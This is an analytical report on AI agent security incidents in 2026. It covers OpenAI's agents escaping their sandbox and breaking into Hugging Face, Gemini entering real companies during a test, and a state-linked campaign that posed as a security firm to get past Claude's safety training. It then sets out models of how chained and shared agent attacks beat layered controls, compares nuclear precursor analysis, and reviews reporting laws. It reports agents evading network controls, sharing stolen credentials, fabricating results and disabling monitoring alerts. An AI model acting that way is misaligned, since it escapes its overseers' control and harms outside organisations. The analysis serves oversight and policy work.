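Much activity also goes unreviewed for a long time. OpenAI is reviewing activity one month at a time, working backwards from July, so its list of incidents will probably grow even if its agents have stopped misbehaving. That growth could look like a worsening trend.

Victims may also never notice a quiet break-in, and two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents hadn't. Suppose an agent breaks into a stranger's system in one session out of 10 million, and victims detect and trace one break-in out of 20. A billion sessions would then produce 100 break-ins, and the public could learn of five. The lack of well-documented attacks by customers' agents is therefore evidence that such attacks are rare, but not that they never happen.

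Companies also decide what to disclose and how to describe it. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after outsiders had rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint that Anthropic told Congress its incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and later backed away from that explanation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

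Independent reviewers see more evidence than the public but can't always publish it. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of that evidence.

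METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators in September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR wants companies to track incidents systematically and let outside experts lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, those experts should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would help explain why incidents happen. Measuring how often they happen to the public would also require searching a random sample of customers' agent sessions and publishing both the number of serious incidents and the sample size.

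## Autonomous cyber agents: chained steps, many agents and deliberate attackers

The known cases from ordinary use are fairly mild, partly because few customers want an agent to break into anything. But attackers do, and agents can now plan and carry out much of an intrusion by themselves.

### Tests that can reach outsiders

An agent with internet access can harm outsiders during a test before anyone reads the log, whereas a chatbot's dangerous answer stays in the log, where the company can read it before deciding on a release. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Gemini got into the protected systems of three real companies in May 2026 after misidentifying them as part of the exercise. The public learned of this only in September. In one run, the model tried passwords until one worked. In the other two, it used login details that it found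 in public code repositories. Google says that Gemini stopped when it identified the companies as real and that it did no damage. Google doesn't count the behaviour as misalignment.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google had been one of the only AI labs without such a disclosure. The case adds a fourth developer, but it is less independent evidence than a case from a new developer would usually be, because Irregular, which built Anthropic's exercises, also ran this test. Irregular reported similar mistakes. The fictional target's name matched a real internet domain, and some test environments accidentally had internet access.

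Thorough testing can itself cause harm. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 runs. If the agents had open internet access during those runs and broke into real organisations at the rate in Anthropic's July review, about 4.3 per 100,000 runs, the testing would cause about 13 break-ins. Closing the network would prevent this, but it would also make the test less like real use.

### How reliability compounds

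An intrusion is a chain of steps. An agent might have to find a way in, obtain a login, gain wider permissions, move to another machine and copy out data, and each of these may take several steps. If there are n steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability p, and any failure ends the attempt, then

P(success) = pⁿ.

| Success per step | Completes 20 steps | Completes 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
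| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 95% to 99% makes it about 60 times as likely to complete 100 steps. Suppose a company gives the 95% model 50 attempts at a 100-step attack. There is a 74% chance that every attempt fails, and the company might reasonably report that the model can't do it. The next model, at 99%, would succeed in more than a third of its attempts. A tester who also recorded how far each attempt got would have more warning. On average, the 95% model completes about 19 steps before it fails, and the 99% model completes about 63 of the 100.

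A finding that a model can't complete an attack can therefore go out of date quickly. OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't carry out such attacks on hardened targets was two days old when the July break-in began. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that the July agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments". The research prototype did most of that work, but it was about the same size as Sol, so success didn't require a much bigger model.

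The formula assumes, not quite correctly, that steps succeed or fail independently and that the agent gets one try at each. Failures often cluster, for example because some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an agent never fails a step on half of its targets and succeeds at 90% of steps on the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it completes 20 steps 56% of the time, not the 36% that the formula gives.

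Retrying makes a bigger difference. If the 95% agent gets two tries at each step and the second is as likely to succeed as the first, it fails a step only 0.25% of the time. It then completes 20 steps 95% of the time and 100 steps 78% of the time. OpenAI's agents did retry. On 9 July one of them took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it got out through Artifactory instead.

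More tries don't help with a step that is beyond the model's ability, and against a real target each try may also alert a defender. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, gets the agent caught with probability c, and otherwise costs it nothing. The chance of getting through one step is then

p / (p + c).

If p is 50% and c is 1%, the agent gets through 20 steps 67% of the time. If c is 10%, that falls to about 3%. For an agent that can keep trying, the defender's alertness may matter more than the agent's reliability. A test with nobody watching for intruders will therefore overstate what an agent could do to a well-monitored company, but it may be about right for the many companies that are poorly monitored.

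### Many runs and shared discoveries

A company that runs an agent often enough will see even rare behaviour, for the same reason that a long session is riskier than a short one. At the July rate of 4.3 per 100,000, the chance of at least one break-in is about 4% in 1,000 independent runs, 35% in 10,000 and 99% in 100,000. A team that tries 1,000 runs will therefore probably see no break-in, even if one is likely at the scale of a large developer. If we count the six runs as three separate incidents, the chance in 100,000 runs falls to about 88%.

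Agents that share what they find can do much better than the same number of agents working alone. Suppose m agents attempt the same n-step attack. If they work separately, at least one of them has to complete the whole chain, and the chance of that is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

If they share every discovery, each step needs only one success by any of them, and the chance becomes

(1 − (1 − p)ᵐ)ⁿ.

If 50 agents work separately on a 20-step task, and each has an independent 10% chance of completing any given step, the chance that at least one agent finishes the task is less than one in a billion billion. If they share their progress, so that each step needs only one agent to succeed, the chance rises to about 90%.

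One of OpenAI's agents posted a server credential on the agents' message board, and an agent in a separate run later used it to obtain more credentials. An agent also confirmed that it could make a Hugging Face server run a command, but didn't do so. Soon afterwards, an agent used the same method to run a command on the server.

The 90% figure is too high for real agents, because copies of one model share its weaknesses. If there were a 2% chance at each step that no copy could manage it, the group's chance of success could not exceed 67%, however large the group was. Some discoveries are also hard to pass on, and a large group is easier to notice, as OpenAI found when the agents' traffic took down Artifactory. Still, a test of one agent can greatly understate what a group could do.

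OpenAI calls the July attack by its own agents the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation. It predicts that attackers will refine such groups and use them for more sophisticated attacks on chosen targets, and it says companies should treat this as "a credible near-term threat".

The forecast rests mostly on one accident involving an unreleased model, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in its recommendation that companies use more AI for defence. But the reasoning seems sound, because the July agents had to invent a way to communicate and persuade one another to join in, while an attacker can give agents a shared channel and a target. The timing is much less certain because it depends on when attackers get models as good as the prototype.

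OpenAI advises companies to use several independent controls, so that an agent has to defeat all of them. If three controls each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. A group that makes 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The controls therefore have to detect attempts as well as block them, so that someone can cut the agents off before they make that many.

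### Attackers who choose the conditions

When someone deliberately misuses an agent, its skill matters far more than its inclinations, so a cyber evaluation can be a good guide to the risk even if the agent would behave differently with ordinary customers.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. A group that Anthropic labelled GTG-1002 and linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

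The attackers got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be a security firm that was testing its clients' defences. Anthropic's models made a similar mistake in 2026, when they accidentally treated real companies as part of an authorised exercise. The test incidents are therefore quite direct evidence about misuse, because they show how readily a model accepts that an attack is only a test, a belief that attackers have reason to encourage.

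The remaining 10 to 20% of the work, which humans do, also matters. Suppose an intrusion has 20 steps and the agent succeeds 99% of the time at 17 of them, but only half the time at the other three. It completes the intrusion alone about 11% of the time. If a skilled person takes over the three hard steps and never fails, the success rate rises to 84%. A test that requires the agent to do everything can therefore make a model look much less useful to an attacker than it is.

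Later cases suggest such attacks are spreading beyond states. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop, a security news site, highlighted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits in bulk, and breaches linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In an Associated Press story, Anthropic said that elaborate attacks no longer require sophisticated skills and that one person can now pose a threat that wasn't possible a year earlier.

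An analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 supports the same view. It concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, roughly how well they organise the model's work into an operation, rather than in technical skill.

These cases prove that misuse happens, but we can't tell from them how common it is. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they aren't typical. It can see only the attackers it detects using its own models.

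These cases also give the sceptics some support. Only one, a case of illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs), involved Anthropic's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Stronger safeguards and restricted access may have kept attackers away from these models, but the safeguards on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models didn't stop attackers from starting to use them. The attackers also may not have needed more capable models, in which case the strongest models would add to a problem that weaker ones had already created.

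### A trial on a live network

Tests on invented networks don't establish how well agents would do on a real one. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) examined this on a university network of about 8,000 machines. With permission, ten professionals, six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a new system the researchers built, searched the network for weaknesses. ARTEMIS divides the work among several agents and checks their findings before reporting them.

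ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine real vulnerabilities, and 82% of its reports were valid. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional.

ARTEMIS's errors are somewhat reassuring. It raised more false alarms than the professionals did and struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface. It sometimes mistook a failed login for a successful one. An agent that does this during an intrusion will base its next steps on access it doesn't have, instead of retrying the login. The fabricated credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign are a similar problem.

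The university's IT staff also knew about the trial and let through some actions they would normally have blocked, so the chance of getting caught was lower than it would be for a real attacker. However, the trial is a year old, and models have improved a lot since then. It is decent evidence that skill from cyber exercises carries over to real networks, but the results are probably out of date as a measure of how much.

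### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

If AI were already giving attackers a large advantage, it should show up in the records of software vulnerabilities, and it does show up in the number that people find. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reported in mid-November that the year's count of CVEs (published vulnerabilities with a public identifier) had passed 100,000. Jørgenrud (2026), in *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert*, put the count at more than double the 2025 figure.

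Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) used data from the security company VulnCheck to count 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. That was down from 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026).

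If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the total doubles. At 1.4%, for example, they would exploit 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. The number can also rise while the share falls, as has happened here. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, covers figures from Cisco's security researchers, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, covers figures from Google's.

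| Source | Published vulnerabilities | Exploited vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Garrity, first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Hinton, on Cisco's year-on-year comparison | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Greig, on Google's count for January to August 2026 | Monthly number doubled, to 10,740 | 141, compared with 127 in all of 2025 |

Google's count works out to about 212 a year, 67% more than in 2025. The three counts use different lists and periods, so we can't say which increase is right. All three show exploitation growing, but much more slowly than discovery.

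The percentage is a poor measure of danger. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published, because the CVE programme has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers. That raises the count of published flaws without any change in what attackers do. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that some organisations have been clearing backlogs. The percentage also depends on which flaws are counted. According to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*, attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year. That 1% leaves out older flaws, which VulnCheck's half-yearly ratio includes.

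Exploitation also lags behind publication, so some of this year's flaws will join the list later. The most reassuring comparison in Garrity's data avoids this problem by counting only flaws exploited within 31 days of publication. Attackers exploited roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within that time. The comparable figures for 2024 and 2025 were 196 and 194. If AI had made attackers much better at using new flaws, this number should have risen.

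The evidence on speed is mixed. In Garrity's data, the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing as exploited fell from 120 days to 80, but the share exploited on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. An adviser at the security firm Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that attackers take an average of 24 hours to exploit a vulnerability, down from 72 hours in 2025. The two firms are almost certainly measuring different things, but both think attackers have become faster.

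Garrity also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. He concluded that the effect of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest" and that the industry had overhyped it. "Real but modest" seems fair, but researchers found and reported nearly all of these flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it, so we can infer little from the 1.3% about attackers' own use of AI.

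Google Threat Intelligence Group is more worried. Its *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast software flaws are discovered and exploited. The group thinks attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and public announcements than to look for unknown flaws. A patch shows roughly where the flaw was, and attackers can still exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the patch. OpenAI's agents did something similar on 19 July, when they adapted a published exploit for a known flaw to take control of one of OpenAI's machines.

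Attackers also target AI products. Garrity counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities in these products in the first half of 2026. Attackers who broke into one tool for building AI workflows collected credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI's and Claude. If attackers can run a model through a stolen account, a developer's bans will be less effective.

All of these counts miss attacks that don't need a software flaw. Gemini got into three companies with guessed passwords and exposed logins, and Anthropic's models also relied mostly on basic security failings. If criminals' agents did this thousands of times, the number of exploited vulnerabilities might not change.

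### Defenders with the same tools

Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. APNIC cites Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used AI to help resolve hundreds of flaws in one release cycle. By Cisco's count, Microsoft issued an average of about 100 security advisories a month before June 2026 and 1,415 in October. Only one of the October advisories covered a flaw that attackers had already exploited. Cisco's researchers expect the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code.

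Garrity thinks, for now, giving defenders better models is more likely to help them strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. Defenders do have some advantages, since a software company can search its own code without having to hide, and one fix can protect every customer. A fix also removes a step from every attack that depended on the flaw.

But customers have to install the fix. In early 2026 an AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust, a company whose products control access to other systems. Within four days of the public announcement, Google saw one group exploiting the flaw, and within seven days it had seen five more. US government guidance recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, which would have been just in time. Few organisations can work that fast, and it gets harder when one supplier publishes more than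 a thousand fixes in a month.

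## Precursor events in other industries, and how incident reports and courts treat them

Capable AI agents are too new for anyone to know how often a minor incident comes before a major one. People who run nuclear plants, factories and airlines have decades of incident records. They pay particular attention to precursor events, which do little or no harm but get past some of the barriers meant to prevent a serious accident.

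### The valve at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and cooling water began to escape from the reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island later found that the operators had interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because they saw a gauge rising and thought the reactor had plenty of water. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the operators closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, and the event had no serious consequences.

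Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. They too cut back the emergency water, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak lasted more than two hours, and the core was severely damaged. The accident began almost exactly as the Davis-Besse event had, according to *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, an essay by Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor during that earlier event.

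The first event was therefore a very good guide to how the second would happen, but nobody passed the warning on to the plants. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, had written that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and an engineer at another power company had also raised the problem.

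The warning before the Three Mile Island accident looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the next failure led to a damaged core. About one in ten is an alarming rate, but anyone who had predicted a serious accident after each of the first nine failures would have been wrong every time.

### Scoring an event by what could have happened

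The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Analysts screen the event reports that plants have to file, recently 100 to 200 a year, and discard about 85% of them. For each of the rest, they take a computer model of that plant, mark whatever failed as failed, and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. If the event began with something like a power cut, the model then gives

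P(core damage | what actually happened).

If equipment was merely out of order for a while, the analysts calculate how much that raised the chance of core damage over the period. An event usually counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

In February 1996, for example, a transformer shorted out during a storm at the Catawba 2 reactor and cut off its outside power. A breaker then failed to close, so one essential circuit had no power for nearly two and a half hours. The programme estimated the chance of core damage at 2 in 1,000. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the plant's other emergency generator had a 5% chance of failing too, and the operators would then have had a 4% chance of not restoring power in time. The chance of core damage would be 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000. The real model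 adds up many such sequences of failures.

A high score doesn't mean that an accident will follow. The programme scored a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry at 40% and a 1978 event at Rancho Seco at 30%, but neither damaged a reactor core. The 1977 Davis-Besse event scored only 0.1%, although it closely matched the later accident. The score covers what could have happened at that plant on that day, and leaves out the chance that the same fault will occur at another plant running at full power.

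The scores fit the accident record better when added together. The programme lists 45 significant precursors from 1974 to 2002, and their scores sum to about 1.0, which implies roughly one core-damage accident from events like these. One did occur, at Three Mile Island, but the programme leaves it off the list because it damaged the core. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because two events supply 0.7 of the total and analysts already knew about the accident when they scored the earlier events.

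The list would have been a poor predictor of where the accident would happen. Davis-Besse accounts for seven of the 45 events but never had a core-damage accident, while the reactor that did have one appears only once. If AI is similar, the developer with the most published incidents will not necessarily be the first to have a disaster.

Counting precursors is much less informative than scoring them by risk. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), two of the decade's 74 precursors make up about 65% of the total risk. A count of "tens of thousands" of AI incidents could likewise consist almost entirely of events that pose little risk.

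### Minor injuries and major accidents

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Many safety managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents. Later researchers couldn't check the ratio because they couldn't find Heinrich's original records.

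Other fields have far more minor events than serious ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused no harm. But a ratio like this doesn't show that minor and major accidents have the same causes. Suppose a refinery has 290 slips and cuts for every 10 gas leaks, and only the leaks kill people. Preventing every slip and cut would reduce accidents by 97% but prevent no deaths.

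In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken declining injury rates as a sign that its refining processes were safe. Those rates include accidents such as falls from ladders, whose causes have little to do with the causes of an explosion.

Wei and Heim also cite research that reducing near misses can reduce harm, which makes sense where the two share a cause, as they may with AI agents. OpenAI says most of the cheating it sees is agents looking up answers. The July break-in at a company was far more serious, but it also grew out of agents trying to get past a scorer on tasks they couldn't solve. That is better evidence of a common cause than anyone has for ladder accidents and explosions. Still, a developer could stop nearly all the harmless cheating by filtering out answer websites,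 without changing what leads agents to the worst cases.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. Their airline warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn those at other airlines.

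The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1975, lets pilots and others report near misses. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. Names are removed from the reports, and the regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim say the system has received more than two million reports and has turned up safety information that no other source had. The system also sends out warnings about problems such as faulty navigation aids and confusing procedures. Its reports can't show how common a hazard is because people choose what to report.

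Wei and Heim doubt that the same system would work for AI. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a railway version. AI developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Also, a pilot who nearly hits a mountain knows it and can report it, but OpenAI's staff didn't know that their agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Applying the precursor method to the Hugging Face break-in

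Some experts had expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", and *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) asked whether the break-in was that event. The 1977 event at Davis-Besse seems a closer match. The agents did some harm, but the most serious outcomes didn't happen.

A precursor analysis must specify the bad outcome it is concerned with. Nuclear engineers use core damage, but AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent. One plausible choice is malicious code from the agents reaching Hugging Face's customers, since an agent submitted a change to the company's code.

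| Barrier | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| The agents' own restraint | Failed in most agents that had been on the message board for several hours |
| OpenAI's cyber classifiers | Switched off |
| The sandbox's network limits | Failed |
| OpenAI's response to its security alert | Failed, as staff let the run continue |
| Hugging Face's internal access controls | Failed on several groups of machines |
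| Hugging Face's review of code changes | Held |
| Hugging Face's detection of intruders | Worked, but only after the agents had gained wide access |

The agents got past the first five barriers, although one of them wasn't switched on. To reach customers, their code still had to get through review and into the product before Hugging Face locked the agents out, and then it had to do serious harm. So

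P(serious harm to customers | the break-in) = r × d × h,

where r is the chance that reviewers approve the change, d the chance that it reaches customers before Hugging Face stops the agents, and h the chance that it then does serious harm. Each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

Nobody knows these numbers, and the answer depends so heavily on them that any single figure would be a guess. If each is 1%, the answer is one in a million, which would barely count as a precursor at a nuclear plant. If each is 50%, the answer is 12.5%, higher than all but two of the 45 nuclear scores.

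Nuclear engineers can assess precursors better because they have failure rates. Plants test their emergency generators every month, so after enough tests they know how often one fails. Nobody regularly sends an agent's disguised malware to code reviewers to see how many approve it. AISI's reruns of the attack on the myNetwork project are a start because they measured how often a model would continue an attack, but they covered only one barrier and one situation.

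The rates would also go out of date quickly. The NRC's 2024 report found no new ways for components to fail in the past decade. But AI developers replace models within months, and a newer model may be better behaved but also better at getting past a reviewer.

Multiplying each barrier's chance of failing also underestimates the risk if barriers fail together. If two switches that shut down a reactor each failed once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures were independent, both would fail together once in a million attempts. At the Salem 1 reactor in 1983, both switches failed together twice, three days apart, because the same part had jammed in each. An operator had to shut the reactor down by hand.

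A single cause may also defeat several AI safeguards at once. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5's written argument that nothing was real would have misled a monitor as well as the model. Agents can also look for a way around whatever stops them, as OpenAI's did when the company repaired Artifactory, its package service. Mechanical parts such as switches don't do this, so even accurate failure rates from past incidents might be too low for the next one.

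Even without a probability, we can still compare incidents. The Hugging Face break-in got past more barriers than the attack on myNetwork, so it seems the more serious precursor.

### What to record and investigate

Wei and Heim's framework for incident reporting lists seven choices: the system's purpose, who sends and receives reports, what kind of incident they cover, how far the risk has turned into harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made.

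The most useful of these for prediction is how far the risk has materialised, which they divide into four stages. A hazard is a condition in the system, such as the unknown flaw in Artifactory. It becomes a situation when outside conditions make it matter, for instance when agents with a reason to get out can use the flaw. The third stage is a near miss, like the myNetwork case, and the fourth is a harm event, like the break-in. Researchers could estimate how often one stage leads to the next if companies reported all four, but not if they reported only harm events.

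Wei and Heim warn that one reporting system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine are less likely to report. That suggests separate channels, with compulsory reporting of serious harm and more protection for people who report near misses.

Incident reports alone won't explain why an agent misbehaved. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is close to the question the nuclear programme asks. METR also wants them to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes address its cause. It suggests retraining without parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation would provide much better evidence about future models than a list of what went wrong, but METR says it could take weeks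 or months.

Public databases are much cruder. The OECD monitor's conflicting labels for the summer's events seem to depend on what a journalist chose to write about. The entry marked "hazard" is based on an article about possible catastrophes and the need for regulation, while the one marked "incident" is based on reporting about the break-ins. A ratio of near misses to harm calculated from these labels would partly measure news coverage.

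### Which test incidents companies must report

California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. The definition is narrow, since three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside evaluations designed to bring out such behaviour.

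California officials said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the threshold for compulsory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A rule limited to death, injury or catastrophe wouldn't have covered the stuck valve at Davis-Besse either. The nuclear programme works because plants have to report equipment failures that hurt nobody.

Large developers must also send California regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. These summaries may help officials learn of some dangers earlier, but they are a poor substitute for reports of what a company's agents did.

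The European Union's law is broader. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the law required a report of the break-in but may not cover future incidents. GovAI says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but that the rules don't require an independent investigation.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Would it require a report of a break-in like July's? |
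|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, according to state officials |
| EU AI Act | In force for this purpose | Yes in July's case, according to Herbosch; less certain for others |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not, unless it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm |

New York will require reports within 72 hours, but the public won't have a right to see them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). China and South Korea have reporting rules too, though Wei and Heim describe China's as requiring companies to report illegal content, which is a different problem.

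In August, Whitford (2026) identified a gap in how the US handles serious incidents in testing and training that pose no imminent catastrophic risk, in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*. In late November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

Exemptions can also reduce what companies disclose. Wei and Heim describe American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, so companies didn't report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. SB 53's exemption for evaluations could similarly let a company leave incidents unreported if it describes its tests broadly enough.

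### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, used a flawed test environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation.

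California is asking a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices. It also seeks repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press in a statement that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that stray from their instructions. The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

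The warning signs in May and June give considerable support to the state's claim of foreseeability. OpenAI could still be right that the combination of causes was rare, because an event can be foreseeable without being likely. The nuclear regulator treats a one-in-a-million chance of core damage as worth recording.

The suit doesn't settle whether customers' agents will behave the same way. The state argues that testing itself endangers the public. Its complaint says OpenAI tries to reduce these risks with safeguards in its released models but leaves them out during testing, which is close to what the sceptics say. OpenAI's defence that every major lab has found the same problem supports the other side. If that is true, the problem is harder to blame on one company's faulty test.

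The Associated Press also reports that the state cites a finding OpenAI disclosed in October, that agents in use inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. METR's catalogue from May contained no such case. In precursor analysis terms, an agent that can do this may remove the barrier that would have revealed its other failures.
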